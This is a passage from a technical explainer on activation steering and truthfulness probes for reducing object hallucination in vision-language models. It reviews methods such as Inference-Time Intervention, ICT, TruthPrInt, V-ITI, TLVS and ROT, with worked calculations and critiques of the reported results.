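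The evidence on whether one direction is enough is mixed. Liu and colleagues got the same hallucination rate on MMHAL-Bench, 51.04%, with one principal component as with three. With Nullu, deleting two directions barely changed CHAIR_S (20.2%, compared with 20.4% unedited), while deleting four lowered it to 15.2%. Deleting eight or sixteen helped less, giving 17.8% and 17.2%. The unedited score varied by 2.8 points between repeated runs, so the differences among four, eight and sixteen may be noise, but a single shared displacement does not easily explain why deleting two directions failed.

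## Training a truthfulness probe and acting on what it finds

An edit that is more selective than a mean shift needs an estimate of where the model is making errors. A truthfulness probe is a classifier that provides this estimate as a probability that the content is faithful to the image.

### Fitting and testing the classifier

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record hidden states and label each one. In the kitchen caption, the state just before "sink" gets the label "faithful" and the state just before "chair" gets "hallucinated".
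2. Fit a classifier to the labelled states.
3. Test it on images that played no part in the training. If states from one photograph are on both sides of the split, the probe can score well by recognising the photograph.
4. Use the probe to choose which attention heads to edit, to decide when to edit, or to supply the direction of the edit.

The standard probe is a logistic regression:

P(faithful | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

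Here w has one weight for each number in the hidden state h, and b is a constant. With y = 1 for faithful states and y = 0 for hallucinated ones, training adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

For example, if w is (1, −1) and b is 0, the state (4, 3) has a score of 4 − 3 = 1 and a probability of 0.73, while (2, 3) has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

A small neural network can detect patterns that a linear probe cannot, but this may not help much. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) reports only small improvements from replacing a linear probe with a two-layer network on Qwen3-VL. *HALP* (2026) uses probes to predict the risk of hallucination before the model generates any tokens.

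The weights w can be a poor steering vector even when they classify states well. This is true even though moving h along w raises P faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. Suppose the second number in a state is the brightness n of the photograph, and the first number is n + 1 in faithful states and n − 1 in hallucinated ones. Subtracting the second number from the first always gives 1 or −1, so w = (1, −1) separates the two groups perfectly. But the mean difference between the groups is (2, 0), while moving along w also lowers the brightness number.

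The hallucinated state (2, 3) comes from a photograph of brightness 3. Adding the mean difference gives (4, 3), the faithful state for the same photograph. Adding w gives (3, 2), which the probe also classifies as faithful, but this is the state for a darker photograph. The probe uses brightness only to cancel out noise, but an edit along w also changes the brightness.

### Inference-Time Intervention

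The method comes from work on text models. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers, giving 5,918 pairs, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained one logistic probe per head on four fifths of the pairs. Many probes were no better than chance on the remaining pairs, but the best classified 83.3% of them correctly.

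This was about 40 points better than the model's own answers. Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model has information about truth that it doesn't use when it answers. That may be right, although judging a supplied answer is also easier than producing one.

For the edit, they picked the K heads with the most accurate probes (48 in their main setting) and changed each head's output x at every new token:

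x' = x + ασθ

θ is the chosen direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. They tried several directions, each at its own best strength:

| Direction | Truthful and informative (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 2.16 |
| Random | 31.2 | 2.19 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 2.21 |
| Mean difference | 42.3 | 2.41 |

The joint score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by always answering "I have no comment". Shifting activations along the probe's weights scored only 3.6 points higher than shifting them in a random direction. Li and colleagues therefore used probes to choose which heads to edit and a mean difference to shift those heads' activations. Editing all the heads gave a joint score of only 35.4%, so choosing among them also mattered.

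Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. The rise from 2.16 to 2.41 means that the model gave the actual next word about 22% less probability on average (in the geometric mean), so the best direction also harmed the model's predictions the most. In a separate comparison that used 5% of the questions, the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the edit and 51.4% for the two together.

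### Choosing heads with noisy photographs

A multimodal truthfulness probe needs labels that depend on the image, which TruthfulQA's questions about the world don't provide. In *ICT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) get these labels by adding noise to photographs. They take 1,500 POPE questions about objects that are present and give the model the text "What is it in the image?" followed by the object's name. The model processes this text once with the clean photograph and once with a noisy copy. The noise covers the whole picture for the image-level edit, and only the object's region, located by a separate detection model, for the object-level edit.

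Because the text is identical and true in both runs, the classifiers learn to distinguish clear from degraded visual evidence, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

Chen and colleagues train a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on each of the model's 1,024 heads. They select the K heads whose classifiers are most accurate and add α times the mean difference between clean and noisy outputs. The most accurate heads for whole-image noise were mostly in early layers, such as 4 and 10, and those for object noise were mostly in later layers, such as 20 and 22. Because the mean differences are computed in advance, generating 80 tokens took only about 3% longer.

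Across all nine POPE sets, LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.8% with both edits. The object-level edit alone reached 85.6% and the image-level edit alone 85.1%, so their effects seem to overlap heavily. In VTI, by contrast, the effects of the visual and textual vectors on CHAIR_S were nearly additive.

The 1,500 training questions come from POPE's COCO random split, which has exactly 1,500 questions about objects that are present in the image. The COCO results are therefore not a clean test. But accuracy rose about as much on A-OKVQA (5.7 points) and GQA (6.3 points) as on COCO (6.0 points), so the overlap doesn't explain the gain.

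All three COCO splits use the same questions about present objects, so it is hard to explain why the edit improved recognition of those objects more on the random split than on the adversarial one. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the unedited model recognised 73% of them in every split, while the edited model recognised 89% on the random split and 80% on the adversarial one. Chen and colleagues chose K and α by grid search, so perhaps they used different settings for different splits, which would make each result somewhat optimistic. The rate of wrong "yes" answers fell from about 15 to 11% on the adversarial split and rose from about 6 to 9% on the random one.

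Chen and colleagues also added the vectors from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen-VL. Accuracy on GQA rose by 4.6 points, nearly as much as with Qwen-VL's own vectors. They conclude that the vectors are universal. This is surprising because the two language models were trained separately, and there is no obvious reason for the same position in a head's output to mean the same thing in both. A less interesting explanation is that Qwen-VL missed many objects, so almost any change that made it answer "yes" more often would have helped. Adding a random vector of the same length could distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

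### How rare errors produce false alarms

Heads are chosen once, before the model goes into use, but a probe that triggers edits has to classify every token, and most tokens are faithful. Suppose a caption has 100 tokens, 5 of them hallucinated, and the probe flags 60% of hallucinated tokens (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of faithful tokens alone (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
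| 5 hallucinated tokens | 3 | 2 |
| 95 faithful tokens | about 5 | about 90 |

About 3 flags are right and about 5 are wrong. The probe classifies 93% of tokens correctly, while a probe that never flags anything gets 95%. Raising specificity to 99% would leave only one wrong flag.

The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

In the example, the posterior odds are 5/95 × 0.6/0.05 = 0.63, or a probability of 39%. TheTPR/FPR ratio, 0.6/0.05 = 12, is the positive likelihood ratio.

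Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated states, which makes the predicted probabilities of hallucination too high for ordinary text. For example, a probe that is well calibrated on such a set may give a token a 50% chance of being hallucinated when only 10% of similar tokens in ordinary text are.

### Going back to an earlier word

Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TruthPrInt*, designed a detector with this problem in mind. They had MiniGPT-4 and other models describe photographs from a collection of 3,439 images that came with detailed reference descriptions. Whenever a model named an object, they recorded the layer-16 hidden state at the token just before the name. They labelled the state as hallucinated if the reference description didn't mention the object. Some of these objects may have been in the photograph, since even a detailed description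 leaves things out. For MiniGPT-4, this gave 2,716 hallucinated and 2,716 non-hallucinated states, and Duan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell them apart.

The detector misclassified more than 20% of states when it had to classify all of them. With a strict threshold, it flagged about 20% of hallucinated states and only 1% of truthful ones, a likelihood ratio of nearly 20.

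In MiniGPT-4's captions, about 5.6% of tokens are object words, and about 10% of those are hallucinated. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore has 56 object words, of which 5 or 6 are hallucinated. At the strict threshold, the detector would flag about one of the hallucinated words and 0.5 correct ones on average, so about 69% of its flags would be right. The detector is usable because it is restricted to object words. With the same error rates on all 1,000 tokens, it would make about 10 wrong flags for every right one.

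However, the main experiments use a threshold of 0.4, which is probably much looser. By the same calculation, a score of 0.4 from a detector trained on balanced data would correspond to a real probability of about 7%.

A flag in TruthPrInt doesn't change any hidden state. Instead, the model goes back to an earlier point in the sentence and tries again:

1. When the detector flags an object, find the word in the sentence so far where the model's top choice had the lowest probability.
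2. Replace that word with the model's next choice and generate the rest of the sentence again.
3. If the detector still finds a hallucination, repeat, up to five times by default.
4. If every attempt fails, keep the one with the fewest flags, return to its first flagged object, and use the second choice there.

In the kitchen caption, the detector might flag the state after "and a wooden". If the model's confidence was lowest at the comma after "sink", it might continue with "beside the refrigerator" instead and never mention the chair.

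Unless the columns of their table are swapped, Duan and colleagues found less uncertainty before hallucinated objects than before real ones. In MiniGPT-4, the lowest confidence earlier in the sentence averaged 0.39 before hallucinated objects and 0.31 before real ones, and it was also higher before hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2. This conflicts with their reasoning that an uncertain word often commits the model to naming something that isn't in the image. Backtracking may still help simply because it gives the model more attempts.

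In captions, the method lowered CHAIR_S from 19.6 to 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5, from 29.5 to 16.9% for MiniGPT-4 and from 23.6 to 11.1% for mPLUG-Owl2. The lowered scores are each 4 to 5 points below Nullu's for the same model. On the original POPE questions, MiniGPT-4's precision rose only from 60.7 to 61.0%, probably because a yes/no answer has almost no earlier text to revise.

Duan and colleagues also argue that different models share "truthful directions". A detector trained on one model's states worked poorly on another's, so they found the 64 main directions of variation in each model and aligned them. After that, a detector trained on MiniGPT-4 had few false alarms on LLaVA-1.5. Both models use Vicuna as their language model and probably inherited much of their structure from it, which makes the result less surprising.

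The results for multimodal models built on other language models are more relevant. With the MiniGPT-4 detector, CHAIR_S fell from 12.0% to 6.2% for Qwen2-VL and from 13.2% to 3.2% for InternVL-2.5. But the alignment formula multiplies the two sets of directions together, which requires both models' hidden states to have the same number of dimensions. Qwen2-VL's have fewer than MiniGPT-4's, so it is unclear how the formula was applied to it.

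The InternVL-2.5 improvement also seems to come partly from less detailed captions. If each faulty caption had one invented object, CHAIR_S divided by CHAIR_I would be the average number of objects per caption, and that number would have fallen from about 2.8 to 1.1. A comparison with a detector that triggers backtracking equally often but at random would show how much of the improvement comes from backtracking alone.

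### Editing only when a head neglects the image

*V-ITI* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to decide when to edit activations, to avoid changing answers that are already right. For example, a correct count of one bag can become two when the model attends too much to the image.

Sun and colleagues train probes to detect what they call visual neglect, using both ordinary and altered images. They cover some images with noise. In others, they take the patches that receive most of the model's attention and replace their vectors with smoothed versions of the other patches' vectors. They train a logistic probe without the constant b for each head, and the best probe was right 87.6% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

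The edit applies only to the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes, and only if a head's own probe gives a probability p of neglect above 0.5:

x' = (1 − α)x + αμ, with α = 0.2p

Here x is the head's normal output, and μ is the output it would have if it attended only to the image. To compute μ, V-ITI drops the attention weights on text and rescales those on image patches so that they sum to 1. For example, if x is (2, 1), μ is (6, 1), and p is 0.9, then α is 0.18 and the new output is (2.72, 1). If p is 0.4 instead, the output stays at (2, 1).

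The vector μ is different for every image and every word. For an image of a kitchen with a bowl, μ contains information from the patches that show the bowl, whereas ICT adds the same vector for every image.

Sun and colleagues tested the parts separately on POPE's COCO questions:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited LLaVA-1.5 | 79.83 |
| Full V-ITI | 87.00 |
| Always on | 84.31 |
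| Probe weights in place of μ | 80.12 |

Using the probe's weights as the direction removed almost all the benefit, much as in Inference-Time Intervention. It also made captions worse, raising the average of the two CHAIR scores from 32.7 to 34.1%, while full V-ITI lowered it to 29.8%. The weights and μ may have very different lengths, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of direction. The "always on" version also edits every head in the selected layers, so its lower score could come from removing the gate, from no longer selecting heads, or from both.

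A more serious problem is that some of the POPE accuracy and F1 scores are inconsistent. On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, an accuracy of A implies an F1 score of at least (2A − 1)/A. V-ITI's accuracy on the random COCO split is 89.74%, so its F1 should be at least 88.6%, but the paper reports 87.72%. The adversarial F1 is also too low for its accuracy, so at least some of the POPE scores are probably wrong. The caption results are more modest and don't have this problem. CHAIR_S fell from 50.0% to 46.1%, and coverage rose from 77.1% to 80.4%.

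Other methods connect detection to editing differently. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses one probe on the outputs of all attention heads and weakens a few heads when the risk is high. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses no probe and starts editing when attention to the image falls below a threshold.

### Why a readable property may not be one the model uses

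Training a probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the later layers use it. For example, a state might encode that a photograph is blurred even though this information doesn't affect which word the model chooses next. Editing that part of the state would then change the probe's output but not the model's answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports direct evidence of this in a text model, Gemma-2-9B. The experiment splits a true/false probe into many small features and ranks them by how closely they match the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's behaviour depends on them. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

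The gap between detecting an error and correcting it can be large. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven text models and then tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions by steering. Steering corrected none of them in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. In every model with at least 410 million parameters, the model's own confidence was also a better detector than the probe.

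This is a harsh test. Roy and colleagues edited only one layer at one position, so the edit may have been too weak or in the wrong place. Pushing the hidden state towards "true" also can't supply a name that the model never learned. That problem is less severe in the kitchen example, because the bowl is in the photograph and the model already ranked "bowl" close behind "chair".

Probes can guide edits better if their training takes the later layers into account. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large downstream effect greatly improved steering, often to about the level of a mean-difference direction. Median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had apparently gained a little accuracy from directions with almost no downstream effect. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) also found that, in multimodal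 models, the best layer for reading can differ from the best layer for editing.

Even components that affect the answer may not have a fixed role. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, hid the image from five models by adding heavy noise, then restored one component at a time to measure how much each one helped. Some components supported the right answer when the model was correct but pushed towards the wrong one when it hallucinated, so strengthening them could help on some photographs and harm on others. Scaling down a different group, which was more active during hallucination, reduced hallucinations by up to 76%. Adding a fixed probe direction to the same components, or removing a mean-difference direction from them, worked less well.

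Several controls help distinguish these possibilities. One is to train the probe on shuffled labels. If it can still learn them, it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. *CARD* (2026), which probes multimodal models for what they represent about a scene, reports accuracies of 91.6 to 100% with true labels and 47.4 to 52.0% with random ones.

To catch a different mistake, Huang recommends using matched statements with opposite truth values. "There is a chair" is true of a room with a chair and false of one without, while "There is no chair" has the opposite labels. A probe that has only learned to detect chairs gets the second statement wrong for both rooms. Neither control shows whether the model uses the property.

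To test whether a learned direction affects a model's answers, researchers have to edit the state along it and compare the result with an edit of the same length in a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does this for correctness in text models. On 617 held-out questions, editing along the learned direction had a statistically significant effect. A random direction changed the result by 0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the learned one changed it by 0.3, but neither change was significant. The random direction in Inference-Time Intervention is a weaker control. If σ was calculated separately for each direction, as the formula suggests, the random edit was probably shorter than the mean shift.

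Editing in both directions also helps. If adding a vector reduces hallucination and subtracting it increases hallucination, the effect is unlikely to come from general disruption, which should do harm both ways. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting their vectors lowered F1 on POPE, which is some evidence that the vectors have the intended meaning.

Adding and subtracting a direction need not have equally large effects. *TRAPSBench* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B that separates questions the model should decline from matched questions it can answer. With a standard prompt, adding the direction raised refusals of answerable questions only from 0 to 1%, while subtracting it cut refusals of unanswerable ones from 10 to 4%. With a prompt that guided the model to decline when appropriate, adding the same direction raised refusals of answerable questions from 11 to 54%. Testing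 only addition with the standard prompt would have suggested that the direction has little or no effect.

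## Choosing the layers, tokens and strength of the edit

Even a good steering vector can have no effect, or do damage, if it is applied at the wrong layer, tokens or strength. Published methods differ widely on all three choices, and few papers vary one while holding the others fixed.

### Why developers often edit the middle layers

Editing the middle layers is a compromise. In the earliest layers, little information has moved from the image patches to the words, while an edit in the last few layers leaves few layers after it to process the change.

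Layer sweeps mostly support editing the middle layers. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), the paper on the DARES method, reports fewer hallucinations on AMBER with edits in layers 5 to 24 than in layers 0 to 4, 5 to 12 or 25 to 27, but the best range also contains the most layers. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) makes a fairer comparison in a text model, testing 28 layers at the same eight strengths relative to the usual length of each layer's hidden states. Steering a story between calm and stormy weather worked best in the middle layers.

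Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, measured how the effect of deleting the image's contribution depends on the layer in six multimodal models. They deleted the contribution at one layer, scaled every deletion to the same root-mean-square size, and ran the remaining layers. They measured the change in the output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

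On 48 questions, they looked for the first layer after the peak where the effect had dropped below 10% of its maximum and stayed low. They call this layer the evidence anchoring boundary. They then compared the effects before and after it on 72 other questions:

| Model | Layers | Boundary | Effect before ÷ effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 12 | 13.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13 | 13.8 |
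| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 60 | 33 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 40 | 18.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 18 | 25.0 |

The ratios are large partly because the rule puts the boundary where the effect has already fallen by 90%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth decline would also satisfy this rule. The drop recurs on new photographs in the second set of questions, but that does not show that it is sudden.

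The boundary is about a third of the way through LLaVA-1.5 and almost two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so a layer number from one paper is a poor guide to another model. The boundary also applies only to this edit. After it, the model's preference between "yes" and "no" continued to develop, and edits at the position where the model answers could still change the answer. The boundary may exist because the attention heads have by then copied most of the information they use from the image patches. Attention maps don't reveal this. In one example, two models still attended to the area around a bowl in late layers, where the edit had little effect.

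Other developers choose the layers where hallucination is visible. *ROT* (Du, Zhan and Yang, 2026) edits layers 6 to 26 of LLaVA-1.5-7B because hidden states there differ most from the surrounding text and image context. This range covers two thirds of the network, and, as with probes, the best layers for detection may not be the best for editing. By contrast, Wu and colleagues edit a single layer in REVIS, where they find that the model suppresses visual information.

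### Key-value caching and edits to the prompt

The choice of tokens matters because the model reuses its earlier work. In each layer, an attention head turns the hidden state at every position into a key and a value, and the state at the current position also into a query q. It then computes

output = Σ wⱼvⱼ, where the weights wⱼ are the softmax of q · kⱼ / √d

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, each a list of d numbers. The keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what information it gets from them.

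Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values don't change as the answer grows. The model computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, including the image patches, and fills the cache. During decoding, it processes one new token at a time and adds that token's keys and values. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each token has a 4,096-number key and a 4,096-number value in each of 32 layers, for a total of 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers.

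The cache gives edits at different positions different lasting effects:

- An edit to the last prompt token directly affects the first word of the answer. Later words are affected through that word and through one cached position among 600 or so.
- An edit to all prompt tokens also changes the cached keys and values of the 576 image patches, which the model uses for every later word.
- An edit to each new token affects the next word directly, and the edited states also enter the cache. If an operator sets α to zero halfway through an answer, the earlier edits remain there.

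In all three cases, an edit to a hidden state changes only the keys and values computed after it, in higher layers.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a method for text models that steers only the last prompt token and the first few generated ones. Such a short edit can affect a long answer partly because later tokens attend to the cached keys and values of the edited tokens. Other schedules reduce the strength gradually. With a starting strength of 1, a linear decline over ten tokens leaves 0.5 at the fifth token, while an exponential decline with a time constant of five tokens leaves 0.37.

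### Editing the cache once

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, edit the cached keys and values before the model begins its answer. They compute the vectors for this edit from 100 COCO examples. For the visual vectors, they use COCO's object outlines to make two copies of each photograph, one with only the object and one with only the background. They then subtract the background copy's cached keys and values from the object copy's. For the textual vectors, they compare the object words in a caption, such as "cat" and "vehicle", with the remaining words.

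They add the visual vectors to every image patch and the textual vectors to the last prompt token, in all layers, and then normalise the result. A little algebra shows what this does before the normalisation. If s is added to the value of every patch, the head's output at each later token changes by

(share of attention on the image) × s

A single edit to the cache works much like steering every new token, with a stronger effect where the model attends more to the image. Adding s to every key instead raises the attention scores of all patches by the same amount, in proportion to q · s. This can shift attention from the text to the image, but not from one part of the image to another, such as from the background to a bowl. Zhang and colleagues measured a shift towards objects, however, which would have to come from the normalisation or from indirect effects.

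They also varied the positions, using LLaVA-1.5:

| Edit | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 13.7 | 75.3 |
| Textual, last token | 40.8 | 12.0 | 76.5 |
| Textual, all tokens | 45.2 | 14.3 | 75.6 |
| Visual, last token | 41.2 | 12.4 | 76.4 |
| Visual, all tokens | 16.8 | 6.2 | 70.3 |
| Visual on all, textual on last | 15.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 |

The visual vectors account for most of the improvement, but only when they are applied to all the patches. That edit also causes the largest fall in F1, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a loss of caption quality. The textual vectors partly reverse this fall.

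The full method lowered CHAIR_S from 39.6% to 20.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat and from 25.8% to 19.2% for DeepSeek-VL-Chat. With VTI, which edits hidden states throughout the answer, CHAIR_S was 35.4% for LLaVA-1.5, 29.2% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 24.0% for DeepSeek-VL-Chat. Generation took at most 2% longer per token with the cache edit and 6 to 8% longer with VTI.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to acting before errors can accumulate. They report that editing during decoding reduces hallucinations but increases the proportion that follow from an earlier hallucination. This proportion can rise even if the number of such hallucinations falls, as long as other hallucinations fall faster. The two approaches also use different contrast pairs and edit different parts of the model, so a direct test of timing would apply the same vectors during prefill in one run and during decoding in another.

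On MME, where each section has a maximum score of 200, the results for count and position were:

| Model | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 143.3 → 163.3 | 133.3 → 128.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 115.0 → 140.0 | 128.3 → 148.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | 153.3 → 163.3 | 133.3 → 138.3 |

Counting improved in all three models, while position got slightly worse in LLaVA-1.5. The counting and position sections each have only 30 images, with two questions per image. Half the score is for individual answers and half for getting both questions about an image right, so one changed answer can move the score by 5 points. The drop for LLaVA-1.5 could therefore come from a single changed answer, and its gain in counting from as few as four. The results are encouraging for counting, but they provide little evidence about whether the edit makes answers about position worse.

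Anyone who implements a cache edit should check whether it can affect the first word of the response, which on POPE is usually the whole answer. An edit made after the prompt has passed through all the layers comes too late to change that word if the model picks it from the same pass.

### Steering the words that depend on the image

An edit during decoding can vary from word to word. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, argue that it should, because only a few words depend heavily on the image. They gave models the same finished answer with and without the image and computed, for each token,

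Δ = log P(token with the image) − log P(token without it)

On AMBER, most tokens had a Δ near zero, and a small fraction accounted for a large share of the total Δ. In the kitchen caption, "oven" would probably have a large Δ and "a" a small one.

Zhang and colleagues report a cutoff high enough to leave some doubt about how concentrated the dependence on the image is, even though it comes from a different dataset. When they selected the least sensitive 5% of tokens for LLaVA-1.5, the cutoff was an absolute Δ of 0.435. Taken literally, this means the image changed the probability of each of the other 95% by a factor of more than 1.5.

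Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering (TLVS) starts with the difference in average hidden state between the 5% of tokens most sensitive to the image and the 5% least sensitive. This difference could partly reflect parts of speech, since nouns probably depend on the image more than words like "of". TLVS then refines this difference vector by gradient descent on answers that people have corrected, so it uses more supervision than a simple mean shift.

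While the model answers, TLVS runs it with and without the image at every step and computes the KL divergence D between the two sets of word probabilities. This sets the strength:

strength = 1.5 × sigmoid((D − 0.0913) / 0.293 − 2.25)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The values 0.0913 and 0.293 are the mean and standard deviation of D in a calibration set.

Suppose that after "and a wooden", the model with the image gives "bowl" a probability of 0.6 and "chair" 0.4. Without the image, it gives "bowl" 0.1 and "chair" 0.9. Then

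D = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) = 0.75

and the strength is 0.75, half the maximum. For a word with the same probabilities in both runs, D is 0 and the strength is 0.11, so the gate never closes completely. A further cap lowers the strength when the model is confident.

This gate may miss some errors. If the model ignores the image and writes "chair" out of habit, the two runs agree and TLVS hardly steers. However, Zhang and colleagues found that hallucinated objects received more steering on average than real ones, so the gate does react to many errors.

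TLVS raised average accuracy on POPE from 85.1 to 89.8% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 86.9 to 87.3% for Qwen2.5-VL. The share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR_S) fell from 46.0 to 31.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.0 to 12.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. Coverage in these captions rose from 78.9 to 82.2% for LLaVA-1.5 but fell from 86.7 to 83.9% for Qwen2.5-VL.

A comparison on AMBER separates the vector from the gate:

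| LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER | Responses with hallucination (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| Initial vector, fixed strength | 35.9 | 45.4 |
| Refined vector, fixed strength | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Refined vector, varying strength | 19.7 | 51.8 |

Varying the strength reduced hallucination further and restored the lost coverage. The pattern was the same with Qwen2.5-VL, where coverage was 48.9% at a fixed strength and 51.2% at a varying one. This is some of the best evidence that timing matters, although a different fixed strength might have done better. The second run more than doubled the time per token, from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

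### Deciding when to intervene from attention

Using attention as the signal takes less extra computation, since the model already calculates it. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* reports that, among about 3,000 object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, those with the least attention to the image were hallucinated about 28% of the time, compared with 9 to 12% for those with more. This supports the paper's method, which edits when attention to the image is low, whereas V-ITI uses probes to decide when to edit.

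In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a more complex pattern in newer models. Before the models named a hallucinated object, their attention to the image was lower than normal in the early layers but higher in the middle and late ones. Attention was also more spread out, and the difference grew as the models got closer to naming the object.

They therefore trained a small network to detect hallucinations from attention over a stretch of several tokens. The training data came from captions of 5,000 COCO photographs, and CHAIR labelled the object at the end of each stretch as real or hallucinated. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the detector found 86% of the stretches that led to a hallucination and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. On InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 87% and 20%.

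HALMES provides only indirect evidence about steering because it uses this detector to switch contrastive decoding on and off. Unlike steering, contrastive decoding leaves no edited states in the cache when it stops.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, four of the five contrastive methods that Hu and colleagues tested made hallucination worse when they ran at every step. CHAIR_S was 33.6% with ordinary sampling, 31.2–38.8% with the five methods, and 29.0–31.8% with HALMES.

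Intervening less often was not enough to produce this benefit. HALMES switched the contrast on at about 70% of steps, so Hu and colleagues compared it with switching at random for 70% of steps. The results below are averages over the five methods on 100 photographs:

| Contrastive decoding | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.0 | 14.5 | 38.8 |
| Every step | 36.4 | 13.1 | 40.7 |
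| Random 70% of steps | 36.9 | 14.6 | 40.8 |
| HALMES | 32.4 | 12.3 | 44.8 |

This is a good control that papers on gated steering could easily include. But 70% is far more than the few critical tokens that TLVS is meant to target. The detector learns from text that ends just before an object's name, but it runs at every step, which may cause many unnecessary interventions.

The benefit also only partly carried over to AMBER. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated in 35.6% of responses with ordinary sampling and in 37.3 to 40.0% with HALMES and any of the five methods. The gate reduced the harm from some of the methods, but none beat ordinary sampling. For InternVL3.5-8B, four of the five gated methods did.

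### Adding a vector or rotating the state

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both its direction and its length, whereas Du and colleagues change only the direction. For example, if the state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the edit should move it towards the direction (1, 0), the angle between them is 53.1 degrees. Rotating the state halfway gives (4.47, 2.24), which still has length 5. Reaching the same direction by addition requires adding 5 × (1, 0), which gives (8, 4), with a length of 8.9.

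The extra length matters because later layers add their own contributions. If the next layer adds (0, 2), it turns the rotated state by 17 degrees but the longer state by only 10. If a state already points the right way, such as (5, 0), rotation leaves it unchanged, while addition doubles its length, giving (10, 0).

However, shrinking (8, 4) to length 5 gives exactly the rotated state, (4.47, 2.24). Addition followed by rescaling can therefore give the same result as rotation if the edit strength is set correctly for each state.

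The larger difference between ROT and a mean shift is the target. ROT computes it afresh for each token from two averages of the previous layer's hidden states, one over the text and one over the image patches, weighted by attention. It measures how far the current state has drifted as

E = 2 − (similarity to the text average) − (similarity to the image average)

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In one example, the invented word "bench" had similarities of 0.41 and 0.24, so E was 1.35. The correct word "fence" in the edited caption had 0.54 and 0.36, for an E of 1.10. If E reaches a threshold, ROT rotates the state towards a mixture of the two averages.

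For LLaVA-1.5-7B, each rotation removes 6.2% of the remaining angle. The edit can happen in 21 layers, and rotations in all of them would remove about 74% of the original angle if nothing else changed (1 − 0.938²¹ ≈ 0.74).

Du and colleagues found that hallucinated tokens were less similar to both the text and the image than normal tokens were. They take this as evidence against the idea that hallucination comes only from relying too much on language. The comparison would be more convincing if it covered only object words, because rare nouns may differ from words like "the" whether or not they are hallucinated.

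After layer 26, ROT smooths the states by averaging each one with the state from the layer before, which roughly halves what each late layer contributes. CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5 was 54.4% without any edit, 40.5% with smoothing alone, 38.2% with rotation alone and 33.0% with both, so smoothing alone achieved about two thirds of the full improvement. Rotation mattered more for Qwen2-VL, where CHAIR_S was 24.2% without any edit, 23.4% with smoothing alone, 21.9% with rotation alone and 21.4% with both.

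Average accuracy on POPE rose from 85.5% to 86.6% for LLaVA-1.5, and coverage in captions stayed at about 75%. These results are good, but they don't show that rotation is better than addition. Showing this would require comparing the two methods with the same target, layers and threshold.

### Finding a strength that is not too large

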